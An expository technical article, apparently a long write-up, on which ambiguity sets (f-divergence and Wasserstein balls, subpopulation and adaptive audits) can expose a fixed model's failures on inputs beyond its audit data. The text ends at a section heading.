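# Which ambiguity sets can represent worst-case inputs beyond the training data in a robustness audit

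## What the audit asks and what counts as beyond the training data

A robustness audit assesses how a fixed, already trained machine-learning model behaves when its inputs change. In the simplest version, the auditor runs the model on a collection of test inputs and counts the errors. That count applies only to the mixture of inputs the auditor collected, and the mixture will change when the model is in use. For example, a clinic may start to admit older patients, or a spammer may reword a message until the filter passes it. An auditor who cannot list all such changes in advance can describe a set of probability distributions over inputs, called an ambiguity set, and compute the model's expected loss under the worst distribution in the set.

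The idea comes from operations research. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so a set defined by these two values also includes implausible distributions that ample data would rule out. From 2013 onwards, researchers therefore built sets of all the distributions near a reference distribution, usually the empirical distribution of the historical data. They can adjust the size of such a set, down to the reference distribution alone.

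In an audit, how the ambiguity set is built matters as much as its size. Most f-divergence balls in use only reweight inputs already in the data, while Wasserstein balls can move those inputs to new values. If a model fails only on inputs that nobody collected, reweighting the collected ones will never expose the failure, however large the set.

### A fixed model and a worst-case risk

Most of the literature on ambiguity sets concerns decisions still to be made, and in machine learning that means training. Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $\ell(\theta, x)$ for its loss on an input $x$, and $\mathcal{Q}$ for the ambiguity set. Distributionally robust training looks for the parameters with the least bad worst case:

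$$\inf_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta, X)]$$

The supremum, written sup, is the smallest number that no distribution in the set exceeds. An audit drops the outer minimisation. The model already exists, $\theta$ stays where it is, and what remains is the worst-case risk, the highest expected loss of that one model over the ambiguity set:

$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(X)]$$

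Kuhn and colleagues treat this inner problem separately and call it "nature's subproblem". It can still be hard, because the search covers infinitely many distributions, but the answer is a single number for one model. A distribution in the set that attains this number is a worst-case distribution. Sometimes none exists, because the expected loss can approach that number without reaching it.

Models trained to be robust still need an audit. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, cite empirical studies in which the performance of algorithms designed to withstand distribution shift, including distributionally robust ones, dropped notably in real settings. They propose evaluating a given model by choosing an unacceptable level of risk and finding the smallest perturbation of the data that produces it. A worst-case risk calculation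 instead fixes the permitted size of perturbation and finds the highest risk it can produce.

### Centre, distance and radius

In this example, a model takes any real number $x$ as input. The auditor has five inputs, $x = 1, 2, 3, 4$ and $5$, and gives each a probability of 0.2. The model is right when $x$ is below 6 and wrong when $x$ is 6 or more. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the expected loss equals the error rate. The measured error on the five inputs is zero. The auditor knows these five results but does not know that the model fails at 6 and above.

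A distribution assigns a probability to every event, here to sets of numbers. Its support is the smallest closed set that carries all of its probability. Put differently, a point belongs to the support when every neighbourhood of it, however small, has positive probability. The nominal distribution is the one at the centre of the ambiguity set. Usually it is the empirical distribution of the audit data, which places probability $1/n$ on each of the $n$ inputs:

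$$\hat{P}_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_{x_i}$$

Here $\delta_{x_i}$ is the distribution with all its probability at the point $x_i$. In the five-point example, the support of the nominal distribution is the set of five numbers. An off-support input is any input outside that support, such as 7 or 3.5, even though 3.5 lies between two inputs on which the model was right.

The ambiguity set is centred on the audit data, which may differ from the data that trained the model. An auditor with black-box access can query the system and observe its outputs but may never see the training set. If both datasets come from the same source, an input that the source cannot produce is beyond both. If they come from different sources, an input can be covered by the training data and still be off-support in the audit.

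The input domain is the set of all inputs the auditor declares possible, whether or not the data contain them. In the five-point example, it is the whole real line. Every distribution in the ambiguity set must place all its probability on the domain. The loss must also be defined everywhere in the domain, because nobody can compute an expected loss over inputs that have no right answer.

Many ambiguity sets are balls. A ball has a centre (the nominal distribution), a distance or divergence $D$ that measures how far another distribution lies from the centre, and a radius $r$, the largest value of $D$ that the set allows:

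$$\mathcal{B}_r(\hat{P}_n) = \{\,Q : D(Q, \hat{P}_n) \le r\,\}$$

If $D$ is zero only between identical distributions, the ambiguity set at radius zero contains only the nominal distribution, and the worst-case risk equals the measured error. Increasing the radius never removes distributions from the set, so the worst-case risk cannot fall. Whether a larger radius adds any off-support inputs depends on $D$.

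Rahimian and Mehrotra (2022), in *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, observe that a set containing only the true distribution gives ordinary stochastic optimisation, while a set containing every distribution on a given support gives robust optimisation, which guards against the worst single outcome. In the second case, with a fixed model and the input domain as the support, the worst-case risk is the highest loss anywhere in the domain, because the set includes distributions that put all their probability on one input. Such an audit makes no use of the data, so its result for a given model depends on how the domain is declared.

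### Missing, impossible or undeclared

"Beyond the data" covers three situations that call for different responses. They depend on the true distribution, the one that produced the audit data.

An input is *unsampled* if it lies in the support of the true distribution but is missing from the sample by chance. It is *impossible* if it lies outside that support but inside the input domain. "Impossible" refers only to the process that generated the data during collection, so an impossible input can appear later if the process changes or someone makes one on purpose. An input is *undeclared* if it lies outside the input domain, in which case no distribution in the ambiguity set gives it any probability. In the five-point example, the number 7 is unsampled if the source occasionally produces sevens, and impossible if it never produces values above 5. No real number is undeclared in that example,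 but a blank field would be.

Unsampled and impossible inputs both lie outside the nominal distribution's support, but they need different remedies. Collecting more data from the same source will eventually bring in unsampled inputs. The auditor has to construct impossible inputs or reach them through the ambiguity set, because that source will never produce them.

Whether a rare group is in the sample at all can depend on one or two records. Suppose one patient in a thousand has a certain condition and the audit data include two such patients. Their records are in the support, so a set that only reweights the data can raise their share. If the data include no such patients, reweighting cannot add any. Even with two records in the data, a third patient with the same condition but a different blood pressure is a new point outside the support.

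Whether a corruption such as blur or background noise is possible under the true distribution depends on how the data were collected. If the microphones that recorded the audit data sometimes stood near a road, traffic noise is possible, and a particular noisy recording may just not have been sampled. The same noise is impossible under the true distribution if all the recordings come from a quiet studio.

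An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make the model fail. Whether it is unsampled or impossible depends on whether the source could have produced it, not on the intent behind it. A reworded spam message is unsampled if an ordinary sender could have typed it. An image with a faint pixel pattern that no camera would record is impossible under a distribution of photographs. Blanchet and colleagues class adversarial examples as data corruptions, which change the support, and distinguish these from sub-population shifts, which keep the support and change the probabilities. This distinction is useful for choosing an ambiguity set because it separates moving inputs from reweighting them. But the support here is that of the observed data, so the distinction doesn't establish whether the source could have produced a moved input.

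The declared domain determines how the audit classifies a new kind of input. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) gives the example of a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, that confidently labels a handwritten digit a cat. The digit is an impossible input if the domain is every image of the right format, but an undeclared one if the domain is photographs of the ten kinds of object. With the broader domain, the auditor must first define what counts as an error, for instance any confident answer, because none of the ten labels is correct for a digit.

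A domain can also be too narrow. If an auditor declares that $x$ stops at 5 because no larger value appeared in the data, the audit excludes the failure at 6, even if the source produces sixes every week.

### What a sample can establish about the support

Barring recording errors, every input in the data belongs to the true support, but data can never rule out that the support also contains other inputs.

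If a region of inputs has probability $p$ under the true distribution, the chance that $n$ independent draws all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. If the five inputs in the example are independent draws and values of 6 or more have a true probability of 0.1, the auditor will see none of them with probability $0.9^5$, or about 59%. By the same formula, after five draws without a value of 6 or more, the usual 95% upper confidence bound on $p$ is about 0.45, so a model with a measured error of zero could be wrong on nearly half of its ordinary inputs.

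The bound shrinks quickly with more data. After 10,000 draws with no hit, it is near 0.0003, roughly $3/n$. But it never reaches zero, so the sample alone can't show that an input is impossible rather than unsampled. Mixing any true distribution with a tiny share $\varepsilon$ of another distribution spread over the whole domain extends the support to the whole domain. Yet with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, all $n$ draws come from the original distribution. When $\varepsilon$ is far below $1/n$, no test on the sample alone can reliably distinguish the mixture from the original. To call an input impossible, the auditor needs knowledge from outside the sample, such as the range of a sensor or a rule that the data-entry form enforces.

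When inputs are continuous and their true distribution has a density, a new draw has probability zero of matching an earlier one. Every new input is therefore off-support, including ordinary ones, so being off-support is not in itself a warning sign.

### Why the convex hull is a poor boundary

Researchers have often used a looser boundary, the convex hull of the data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the data points. In the five-point example, the hull is the interval from 1 to 5, so it contains 3.5 but not 7. By a common convention, a model interpolates on inputs inside the hull and extrapolates on inputs outside it.

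In one dimension, a new input quickly becomes less likely to fall outside the hull as the sample grows. If six inputs come independently from the same continuous source, each has the same chance of being the smallest or the largest, so the sixth falls outside the hull of the first five with probability 2/6. After 50,000 inputs, the chance that the next one falls outside is about 1 in 25,000. In high dimensions, a new input is likely to fall outside the hull even when the sample is large. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that this happens because the volume of a high-dimensional body concentrates near its boundary. In a ball of 100 dimensions, the outer 5% of the radius holds more than 99% of the volume, and the hull of a finite sample leaves most of that shell uncovered.

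Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) generalized the point in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They start from Bárány and Füredi's 1988 theorem about points spread uniformly over a $d$-dimensional ball. As $d$ grows, the probability that a new point lands in the convex hull of $N$ earlier ones goes to one if $N$ is above $2^{d/2}/d$, and to zero if $N$ is below it. At $d = 100$ the threshold is about 11 trillion points, though this is only a rough guide because the theorem concerns the limit. *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (2024) finds a similar exponential requirement for heavy-tailed distributions.

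Real images behave in the same way. Balestriero and colleagues took the 512-dimensional internal representation of a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and kept only a few randomly chosen dimensions. The share of ImageNet test images inside the hull of a million training images was 90% with 10 dimensions, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. Yousefzadeh had reported some months earlier that every test image of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, lies outside the hull of its training set in pixel space. The most distant CIFAR-10 test image was about 3,500 units from the hull, roughly a quarter of the hull's diameter, while two training images were on average 4,838 units apart. He calls this moderate extrapolation, within the scope of the training set, and distinguishes it from inputs outside that scope, such as a digit that a photograph classifier labels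 as a cat.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes the conclusion that networks always extrapolate. He accepts the geometry but objects to the choice of coordinates. A single coordinate gives the position along a curve, even one that winds through many dimensions, yet a point between two others on the curve can lie outside their hull in the surrounding space. He trained an autoencoder to compress the 128 activities of a classifier's last hidden layer into a few numbers and then reconstruct them. Eight numbers, or even four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and most test images lay inside the hull in that smaller space.

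Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated part of this. In their simulations, the required sample size depended on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace containing the data, even when the data lay on a one-dimensional curve. They also warn against judging hull membership from a low-dimensional plot. Each corner of a high-dimensional cube lies outside the hull of the others, but this was lost when they plotted the corners in two dimensions with eight common reduction methods. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check partly answers the warning, because discarding information the classifier needs would have lowered its accuracy. His experiments show that a hull test can give the opposite result in better coordinates, but they cover only modest networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and don't supply those coordinates for other models.

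The two sides agree on the point that matters to an auditor, which is that hull membership is a poor guide to how well a model will do on new inputs. Balestriero and colleagues deny that it indicates performance, and Bonnasse-Gahot finds that closeness to the training data tracks accuracy better. A hull can also include regions with little or no support in the data, as *Everything all at once* (2025), a paper on mixtures of environmental exposures, notes. For example, if a sensor only returned values near 1 and near 5, its hull would still include 3.

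The hull is therefore a weak default for the input domain. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) describes how engineers in optimisation prevent a solver from relying on a learned function outside the hull. It also reports a proposal to enlarge the hull because this restriction may be too conservative. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) makes the same criticism in atomistic modelling, the simulation of materials atom by atom, because the hull test classifies most points in high dimensions as out-of-distribution.

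Whether an input is beyond the training data depends on its direction from the data as well as its distance. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) coins "hyperpolation" for generalising outside the subspace that contains the data, into a dimension along which the data never varied. For example, an audit that uses only daytime photographs provides no evidence of how a model performs in the dark, however many photographs it includes.

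Guarantees beyond the training data do exist, but they require strong assumptions. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, consider functions learned from inputs spread uniformly over a box and tested on any distribution in a larger box, even one with all its probability outside the original. They prove that the error still shrinks at an algebraic rate as training data accumulate. The proof assumes that the target function is holomorphic, a much stronger condition than ordinary smoothness, and that it depends weakly enough on the later input variables. It also covers only models fitted by least squares within particular families of polynomials and neural networks. An auditor who receives a finished classifier cannot assume that any of these conditions hold, and the five correct answers in the example do not rule out a sudden break at 6.

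### What current work asks of an audit

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, give the fullest list so far of what a robustness audit should do. They derived 43 requirements from 74 studies and surveyed 128 practitioners, whose ratings showed 81% agreement. Comments from the survey added a 44th requirement. This support is broad but limited, because about four in five respondents had at most three years' experience assessing or auditing robustness, 57% were between 18 and 24 years old, and nobody has yet tried the requirements in a real audit.

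They define an audit as judging whether the available evidence supports a stated claim about robustness, within a stated scope and against stated criteria. A worst-case risk is one piece of such evidence. They also separate assessing a trained model from improving it, and one respondent warned against "a conflation of auditing with engineering".

Several of the 44 requirements concern inputs beyond the training data. The audit scope should list the disturbances, failure modes, assumptions and justified exclusions. For a worst-case calculation, this means specifying the input domain and justifying whatever it leaves out. The audit data should include enough rare but important cases, and if they do not, the auditor should state how the gap limits the conclusion. The auditor should also test the model under defined stresses, including adversarial examples and distribution shifts, and add other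 methods where one is insufficient. None of the requirements prescribes an ambiguity set, so the auditor still has to determine whether a given set can contain the disturbances listed in the scope.

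## Checking what an f-divergence ball can contain

An f-divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to each input, and does not depend on the distance between inputs. If neither 6 nor 6,000 appears in the data, moving a tenth of the probability from 5 to 6 produces the same divergence as moving it from 5 to 6,000, so a ball of a given radius contains both of the resulting distributions or neither. For some f-divergences, no ball contains either distribution, whatever its radius. An auditor can identify these divergences by checking a single limit before computing any worst case.

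*Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of step-by-step decision models with uncertain probabilities, calls Kullback-Leibler divergence the most common f-divergence both in that field and in distributionally robust optimisation. A Kullback-Leibler ball of any radius around the audit data contains no off-support input.

### The definition and its term for unseen inputs

Let $p_i$ be the nominal probability of input $i$, and $q_i$ its probability under a candidate distribution $Q$. An f-divergence starts from a convex function $f$ of the ratio $q_i/p_i$, with $f(1) = 0$. Many papers write $\phi$ instead of $f$. As long as $Q$ gives probability only to inputs in the data, the divergence is

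$$D_f(Q, \hat{P}_n) = \sum_i p_i\, f\!\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i}\right)$$

An input that keeps its nominal probability has a ratio of 1 and adds nothing to the sum. Because $f$ is convex, the sum cannot be negative.

For an unseen input, $p_i = 0$ and the ratio has no value. A limiting argument fills the gap. Give the unseen input a tiny nominal probability $\varepsilon$, and let $Q$ give it probability $b$. Its term in the sum is $\varepsilon f(b/\varepsilon)$, which equals $b \cdot f(t)/t$ with $t = b/\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, $t$ grows without bound, and the term approaches $b$ times the limit of $f(t)/t$. The literature adopts this value as a convention, for instance in *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025). Kuhn and colleagues build the same limit into their general notation under the name "recession function". With $c_f$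 for the limit, the full definition is

$$D_f(Q, \hat{P}_n) = \sum_{i:\,p_i > 0} p_i\, f\!\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i}\right) + c_f\, Q(\text{unseen}), \qquad c_f = \lim_{t \to \infty} \frac{f(t)}{t}$$

Here $Q(\text{unseen})$ is the total probability that $Q$ gives to inputs outside the data.

### The limit test

If $c_f$ is infinite, putting even a millionth of the probability on an unseen input makes the divergence infinite, so no ball of finite radius contains the resulting distribution. Every distribution in the ball is therefore absolutely continuous with respect to the nominal distribution, meaning that it gives zero probability to any event that has zero probability under the nominal distribution. When the nominal distribution is the empirical distribution of the audit data, only reweightings of the $n$ inputs meet this condition.

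*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) points out that a ball of this kind around a discrete nominal distribution contains no continuous distributions. So if the audit data come from a continuous source, the true distribution lies outside the ball at every radius. With a smooth centre, the ball can contain continuous distributions, but the worst case then depends on how the centre behaves far from the data. In several examples in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021), the worst-case probability of very large values was more sensitive to the tail of the reference model under an f-divergence than under a Wasserstein distance.

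If $c_f$ is finite, unseen inputs can enter. Take a share $b$ of the probability away from the seen inputs, in proportion, and put it on one unseen input $x$. The divergence of the result is

$$f(1-b) + c_f\, b$$

which falls to zero as $b$ does. At any positive radius, the ball therefore contains distributions that give some probability to $x$, and this holds for every $x$ in the input domain. By convexity, no other way of freeing the share $b$ from the seen inputs produces a smaller divergence. The largest unseen probability at radius $r$ is thus the largest $b$ for which this expression stays at or below $r$.

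The table applies the test to six common divergences, with natural logarithms. Its last column gives the largest unseen probability at radius 0.1.

| Divergence | $f(t)$ | Sum over inputs | Limit $c_f$ | Unseen probability at radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | $t \log t - t + 1$ | $\sum q_i \log(q_i/p_i)$ | infinite | 0 |
| Pearson chi-square | $(t-1)^2$ | $\sum (q_i-p_i)^2/p_i$ | infinite | 0 |
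| Total variation | $\tfrac{1}{2}\lvert t-1\rvert$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum \lvert q_i-p_i\rvert$ | 1/2 | 0.100 |
| Hellinger | $(\sqrt{t}-1)^2$ | $\sum (\sqrt{q_i}-\sqrt{p_i})^2$ | 1 | 0.0975 |
| Reverse Kullback-Leibler | $t - 1 - \log t$ | $\sum p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$ | 1 | 0.095 |
| Neyman chi-square | $(t-1)^2/t$ | $\sum (q_i-p_i)^2/q_i$ | 1 | 0.091 |

Some papers list a different $f$ for the same divergence. Reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, for example, often appears with $f(t) = -\log t$, whose limit is zero. Adding a multiple of $t-1$ to $f$ shifts the limit by a constant but leaves the total unchanged, because both sets of probabilities sum to one. This shift cannot make a finite limit infinite, so the test result stays the same.

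### One name for two directions

An f-divergence is usually not symmetric, and authors disagree about which direction a name refers to. *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, by Love and Bayraksan, notes that three earlier papers, by Calafiore, by Hu and Hong, and by Wang and colleagues, use "Kullback-Leibler divergence" for the reverse direction, which it calls Burg entropy. The two directions give opposite results in the limit test, so if a report mentions only a "Kullback-Leibler ball", readers can't tell whether the worst case could have included unseen inputs.

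The chi-square names are just as unreliable. Love and Bayraksan use "chi-square distance" for the Neyman version and "modified chi-square" for the Pearson version, and Gao and Kleywegt do the same. Both papers also write $p$ for the candidate distribution and $q$ for the nominal one, the reverse of the notation here. The formula is a safer guide than the name. For the divergences in the table, if the formula has a nominal probability in the denominator, alone or inside a logarithm, an unseen input makes the sum infinite.

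The scaling of a divergence also matters, but only for how much unseen probability the ball admits. Both papers define total variation without the factor of one half, so a radius of 0.1 admits an unseen probability of at most 0.05. Some authors halve the Hellinger sum, which raises the limit at radius 0.1 from 0.0975 to 0.19. If they also take the square root, the limit drops to about 0.02.

### The five-point example

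In the five-point example, where the model fails only at 6 and above, a Kullback-Leibler or Pearson ball gives a worst-case error of zero at both radius 0.1 and radius 1,000. Any model that gets the five inputs right would get the same result.

An audit that uses a divergence with a finite limit does detect the failure. For Hellinger, the expression above becomes $2 - 2\sqrt{1-b}$, which equals 0.1 when $b = 0.0975$. For Neyman chi-square, it becomes $b/(1-b)$, which equals 0.1 when $b$ is one eleventh, or about 0.091. In both cases, the worst-case distribution puts probability $b$ on inputs of 6 or more, and the worst-case error equals $b$.

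However, these numbers contain little information about the model. A second model that fails only above one million would have the same worst-case errors. Under total variation, the worst-case error rate of any model is its measured error rate plus the radius, up to 100%, if the model fails on at least one input in the domain. A classifier that accepts every image of the right format almost certainly fails on at least one of them, so the auditor learns nothing new from the calculation.

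The divergences also differ in whether the worst-case error can reach 100% as the radius grows. In the example, it does so for total variation at radius 1 and for Hellinger at radius 2, because those balls contain distributions that put no probability on the data. It stays below 100% at any finite radius for reverse Kullback-Leibler and Neyman chi-square. Both become infinite if a distribution gives zero probability to an input in the data, so every distribution in these balls keeps some probability on each of the five points. At radius 1, the largest probability a distribution can put on unseen inputs is 63% for reverse Kullback-Leibler and 50% for Neyman chi-square.

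### Scenarios that pop and scenarios that vanish

Love and Bayraksan classify divergences by this behaviour. They work with a finite list of scenarios, some of which may have zero nominal probability. A divergence can "pop" a scenario with zero nominal probability if the ball contains distributions that give it positive probability, and it can "suppress" a scenario with positive nominal probability if the ball contains distributions that give it zero probability. Popping requires $f(t)/t$ to have a finite limit as $t$ grows, while suppressing requires $f(t)$ to stay finite as $t$ falls to zero.

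- Total variation and Hellinger can pop and suppress.
- Reverse Kullback-Leibler and Neyman chi-square can only pop.
- Kullback-Leibler and Pearson chi-square can only suppress.
- The J-divergence, which is the sum of the two Kullback-Leibler directions, can do neither.

Exchanging the two arguments of a divergence exchanges the two properties, which is why the naming problem has such large consequences.

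When data are scarce, the worst-case distribution can put a large probability on scenarios that were never observed. Love and Bayraksan planned the capacity of two electricity generators against six scenarios of demand and availability. In one run, they counted one observation for each of five scenarios and none for the costliest. They set the radius of a reverse Kullback-Leibler ball to 1.107, the value that standard large-sample theory gives for 95% confidence. The worst-case distribution then gave the unobserved scenario a probability of 63%. In the five-point example, the same radius would put 67% on unseen failures. These figures are not evidence that such events are likely, because with only five observations, a ball wide enough for 95% confidence excludes very little.

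They advise modellers to avoid popping when the scenarios come strictly from observation and nobody understands the problem well in theory. When the list mixes observed scenarios with ones that experts have proposed, they consider popping an interesting option because it can assign a probability to something nobody has observed. This advice is sound for a short list in which an expert has vouched for each entry, but an auditor's input domain is rarely like that. It may include every possible image or string of characters, and nobody has judged whether the worst of them is plausible.

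### Why the worst case adds at most one unseen input

When the limit is finite, a ball contains distributions that put probability on any number of unseen inputs. However, Gao and Kleywegt show that the support of the worst-case distribution is the nominal support plus at most one unseen point, the one with the highest loss.

The last term in the definition, $c_f\, Q(\text{unseen})$, depends only on the total probability that $Q$ gives to unseen inputs, not on how that probability is divided among them. For any distribution in the ball, we can therefore move all of this probability to the unseen input with the highest loss without changing the divergence or lowering the expected loss.

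Gao and Kleywegt assume a finite set of inputs, no two of which have the same loss. An error rate breaks the assumption about losses, because every failure has a loss of 1. In the five-point example, the unseen probability could be placed on 6, on 6,000 or on any mixture of failing inputs with the same worst-case risk, so an auditor should not treat the failing input that a solver returns as the model's main weakness. An infinite domain may also have no input with the highest loss, in which case a worst-case distribution may not exist.

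With a graded loss, the result can depend almost entirely on where the auditor ends the domain. Suppose the loss in the example were $x - 5$ for inputs above 5 and zero otherwise. With a total variation radius of 0.1 and a domain that ends at 100, the worst-case distribution puts a probability of 0.1 on the input 100, and the risk is 9.5. If the domain ends at 1,000, the risk is 99.5. If the domain is the whole real line, the worst-case risk is infinite at every positive radius.

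Gao and Kleywegt found the same effect in a simulated newsvendor problem, with demand between 0 and 100 and equal costs for ordering one unit too many or too few. They drew 50 or 500 observations from a binomial or a truncated geometric distribution, and chose each radius so that the ball would contain the true distribution with probability above 95%. With binomial demand, the worst-case distribution in the reverse Kullback-Leibler ball had a large spike at 100, the top of the permitted range, and the spike was larger with 50 observations than with 500. Geometric demand also produced spikes at the boundary. Gao and Kleywegt call these worst cases unrealistic and prefer the smoother ones from a Wasserstein ball. They base that judgment on what demand usually looks like, but the spike's position follows mathematically from ignoring the distance between inputs, a weakness they also illustrate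 with histograms of photographs.

### When the data already contain a failure

Reweighting is more useful when the model fails on something the auditor has collected. Suppose the model in the example is also wrong at 3, so that its measured error is 20%. A Kullback-Leibler ball can now raise the weight of that input. The smallest radius at which the worst-case error reaches 50% is

$$0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.2} + 0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.8} \approx 0.223$$

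The worst-case distribution gives probability 0.5 to the input 3 and 0.125 to each of the other four. At a radius of $\log 5$, about 1.61, all the probability is on 3 and the worst-case error is 100%.

A failure in the data also changes the worst case for divergences that allow probability on unseen inputs. In a Hellinger ball of radius 0.1, the highest possible error is now about 49.6%, and the distribution that attains it puts no probability on unseen inputs. If the input 3 kept its nominal probability and all the extra error came from inputs of 6 or more, the error would reach only 29.7%. Raising the probability of an input already in the data adds less to the divergence than placing the same probability on an unseen one. So even where a Hellinger, reverse Kullback-Leibler or Neyman ball allows unseen inputs, its worst case includes one only if that input has a strictly higher loss than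 every input in the data. With an error rate, a single observed failure rules this out. Under total variation, both changes add the same amount to the divergence, so an unseen failure may appear in the solution but doesn't raise the risk.

When the loss is the error rate, the worst case depends only on the measured error and the radius, because the ball treats each input separately. For example, with a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.223, every model with a measured error of 20% has a worst-case error of 50%, whichever inputs it gets wrong. To learn more about the model, the auditor needs a graded loss or a restriction to groups defined by the inputs, such as patients above a certain age.

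### Auditing the worst subpopulation

In 2021, Li, Namkoong and Xia proposed evaluating a fixed model on its worst subpopulation above a minimum size, without requiring the auditor to list the groups beforehand. If a group makes up at least a share $\varepsilon$ of the population, the probability of an input within that group is at most $1/\varepsilon$ times its probability in the whole population. An $f$-divergence ball imposes the same limit if $f$ is zero for probability ratios up to $1/\varepsilon$ and infinite for larger ones. Love and Bayraksan show that this choice of $f$ leads to the conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance that averages the loss over the worst share $\varepsilon$ of outcomes.

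In the example with the failure at 3, a minimum share of 40% limits that input's probability to 0.5, so the worst-case error is 50%. With a minimum share of 20%, the input can form a group on its own, so the error is 100%. In the original example, the model is right on all five inputs. No group can include a 6, because the limit of $f(t)/t$ is infinite, so the worst group has an error of zero for every minimum share.

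This kind of audit can expose failures that an average hides, such as a diagnostic model's errors on older patients, even if nobody thought of age as a risk. The data must include enough older patients for this to work. The minimum share is also easier to interpret than a Kullback-Leibler radius, because a clinic can decide to protect every group that makes up at least 5% of its patients.

### An adaptive audit of every large subgroup

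Labels are often the main expense in such an audit. Teams that build on language models commonly check 10 to 50 cases, choose each new case based on earlier results and stop when they have seen enough. This procedure invalidates ordinary significance tests. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, construct a test that remains valid when cases are chosen and testing is stopped this way.

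Let $\mu$ be the distribution of inputs in the intended application, $V(S)$ the system's average score on a subgroup $S$, and $g$ the lowest acceptable score. A failure mode is a subgroup with a share of at least $\varepsilon$ and an average score below $g$. The audit tests two competing hypotheses:

- **The model's hypothesis:** no failure mode exists. In symbols, $V(S) \ge g$ for every subgroup with $\mu(S) \ge \varepsilon$.
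- **The auditor's hypothesis:** the auditor's strategy will find one. From some point within the first $m$ observations, every subgroup that the strategy selects has a score below $g$.

If the auditor rejects the model's hypothesis, the system has failed the audit. If the auditor rejects their own hypothesis, the system has passed.

The test works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by a likelihood ratio after each labelled case. Suppose the lowest acceptable accuracy is 85% and the auditor bets that the system is 60% accurate on a chosen subgroup. A wrong answer from the system multiplies the stake by 0.40/0.15, or about 2.67, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, or about 0.71. If the accuracy is 85% or more, the stake does not grow in expectation, so the probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, however the auditor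 picks the cases and whenever they stop. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the stake must reach 20, and four wrong answers in a row would be enough.

For the auditor's hypothesis, the betting starts only after the budget of $m$ observations is used up. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance before then, because a strategy that has found nothing so far might still succeed later. They also prove that running both tests together keeps the probability of a false rejection at $\alpha$, because the two hypotheses cannot both be true.

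A pass applies to the strategy the auditor used. It covers all large subgroups only if that strategy is certain to eventually settle on a failure mode whenever one exists, and even then only in the limit as the budget grows. Random sampling combined with a suitable model of where the system fails can meet this condition.

Zhou and colleagues first tried the method on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. They simulated the answers of an AI system whose chemistry accuracy ranged from 25–40% in the worst version to 92–96% in a version with no failure mode. The threshold was 85%, the minimum share 5% and the limit 250 observations. They repeated each setting 100 times. An auditor who knew the failing group in advance could reject the model's hypothesis after as few as 15 to 25 observations. Adaptive auditors, which learned from the question text where the system failed, did much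 better than fixed sampling plans. The fixed plans often passed systems that had a failure mode. These passes were statistically correct, because the plans could not find the failure, but a reader could mistake them for evidence of robustness.

The second experiment used real output from a language-model pipeline that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Human annotators had checked 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 comparisons. Overall agreement was 88% but ranged from 58% to 100% across categories, and 11 categories fell below the 83% threshold. The adaptive auditor had no access to the categories but learned to sample the weak ones more often, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor chose it. The experiments support the statistical guarantee well but are weaker evidence about how human auditors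 would perform, because an automated auditor chose all the cases.

The model's hypothesis is stricter than it looks when each input has one fixed score, because the auditor can put all the errors in one subgroup and add correct cases until it reaches the minimum share. With a 5% minimum and an 85% threshold, the hypothesis holds only if the overall error is at most 0.75%. Zhou and colleagues treat the score as random for a given input, and their auditor can find only groups that an input's text helps to predict.

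None of this covers off-support inputs, because a subgroup must have a share of at least $\varepsilon$ under $\mu$, and any set of these inputs has probability zero. Adding them to a larger subgroup doesn't change its average score. If $\mu$ in the five-point example produces only the numbers 1 to 5, the model satisfies its hypothesis for every $\varepsilon$, despite failing on everything from 6 upwards. Rare failures can also go undetected. If values of 6 or more make up 0.5% of inputs, the worst subgroup with a 5% share is still 90% accurate, which is above the threshold.

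Zhou and colleagues also consider an auditor who has no data and generates test cases, by hand or with a language model. These cases can differ from anything anyone has collected, but the audit's conclusion then applies to the generator's distribution, and they advise auditors to describe it that way. If the auditor finds no failure, the system may still fail on inputs that the generator rarely or never produces. Generating the cases replaces the centre of the f-divergence ball but does not change the limit test.

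## Extending an f-divergence ball by changing its centre

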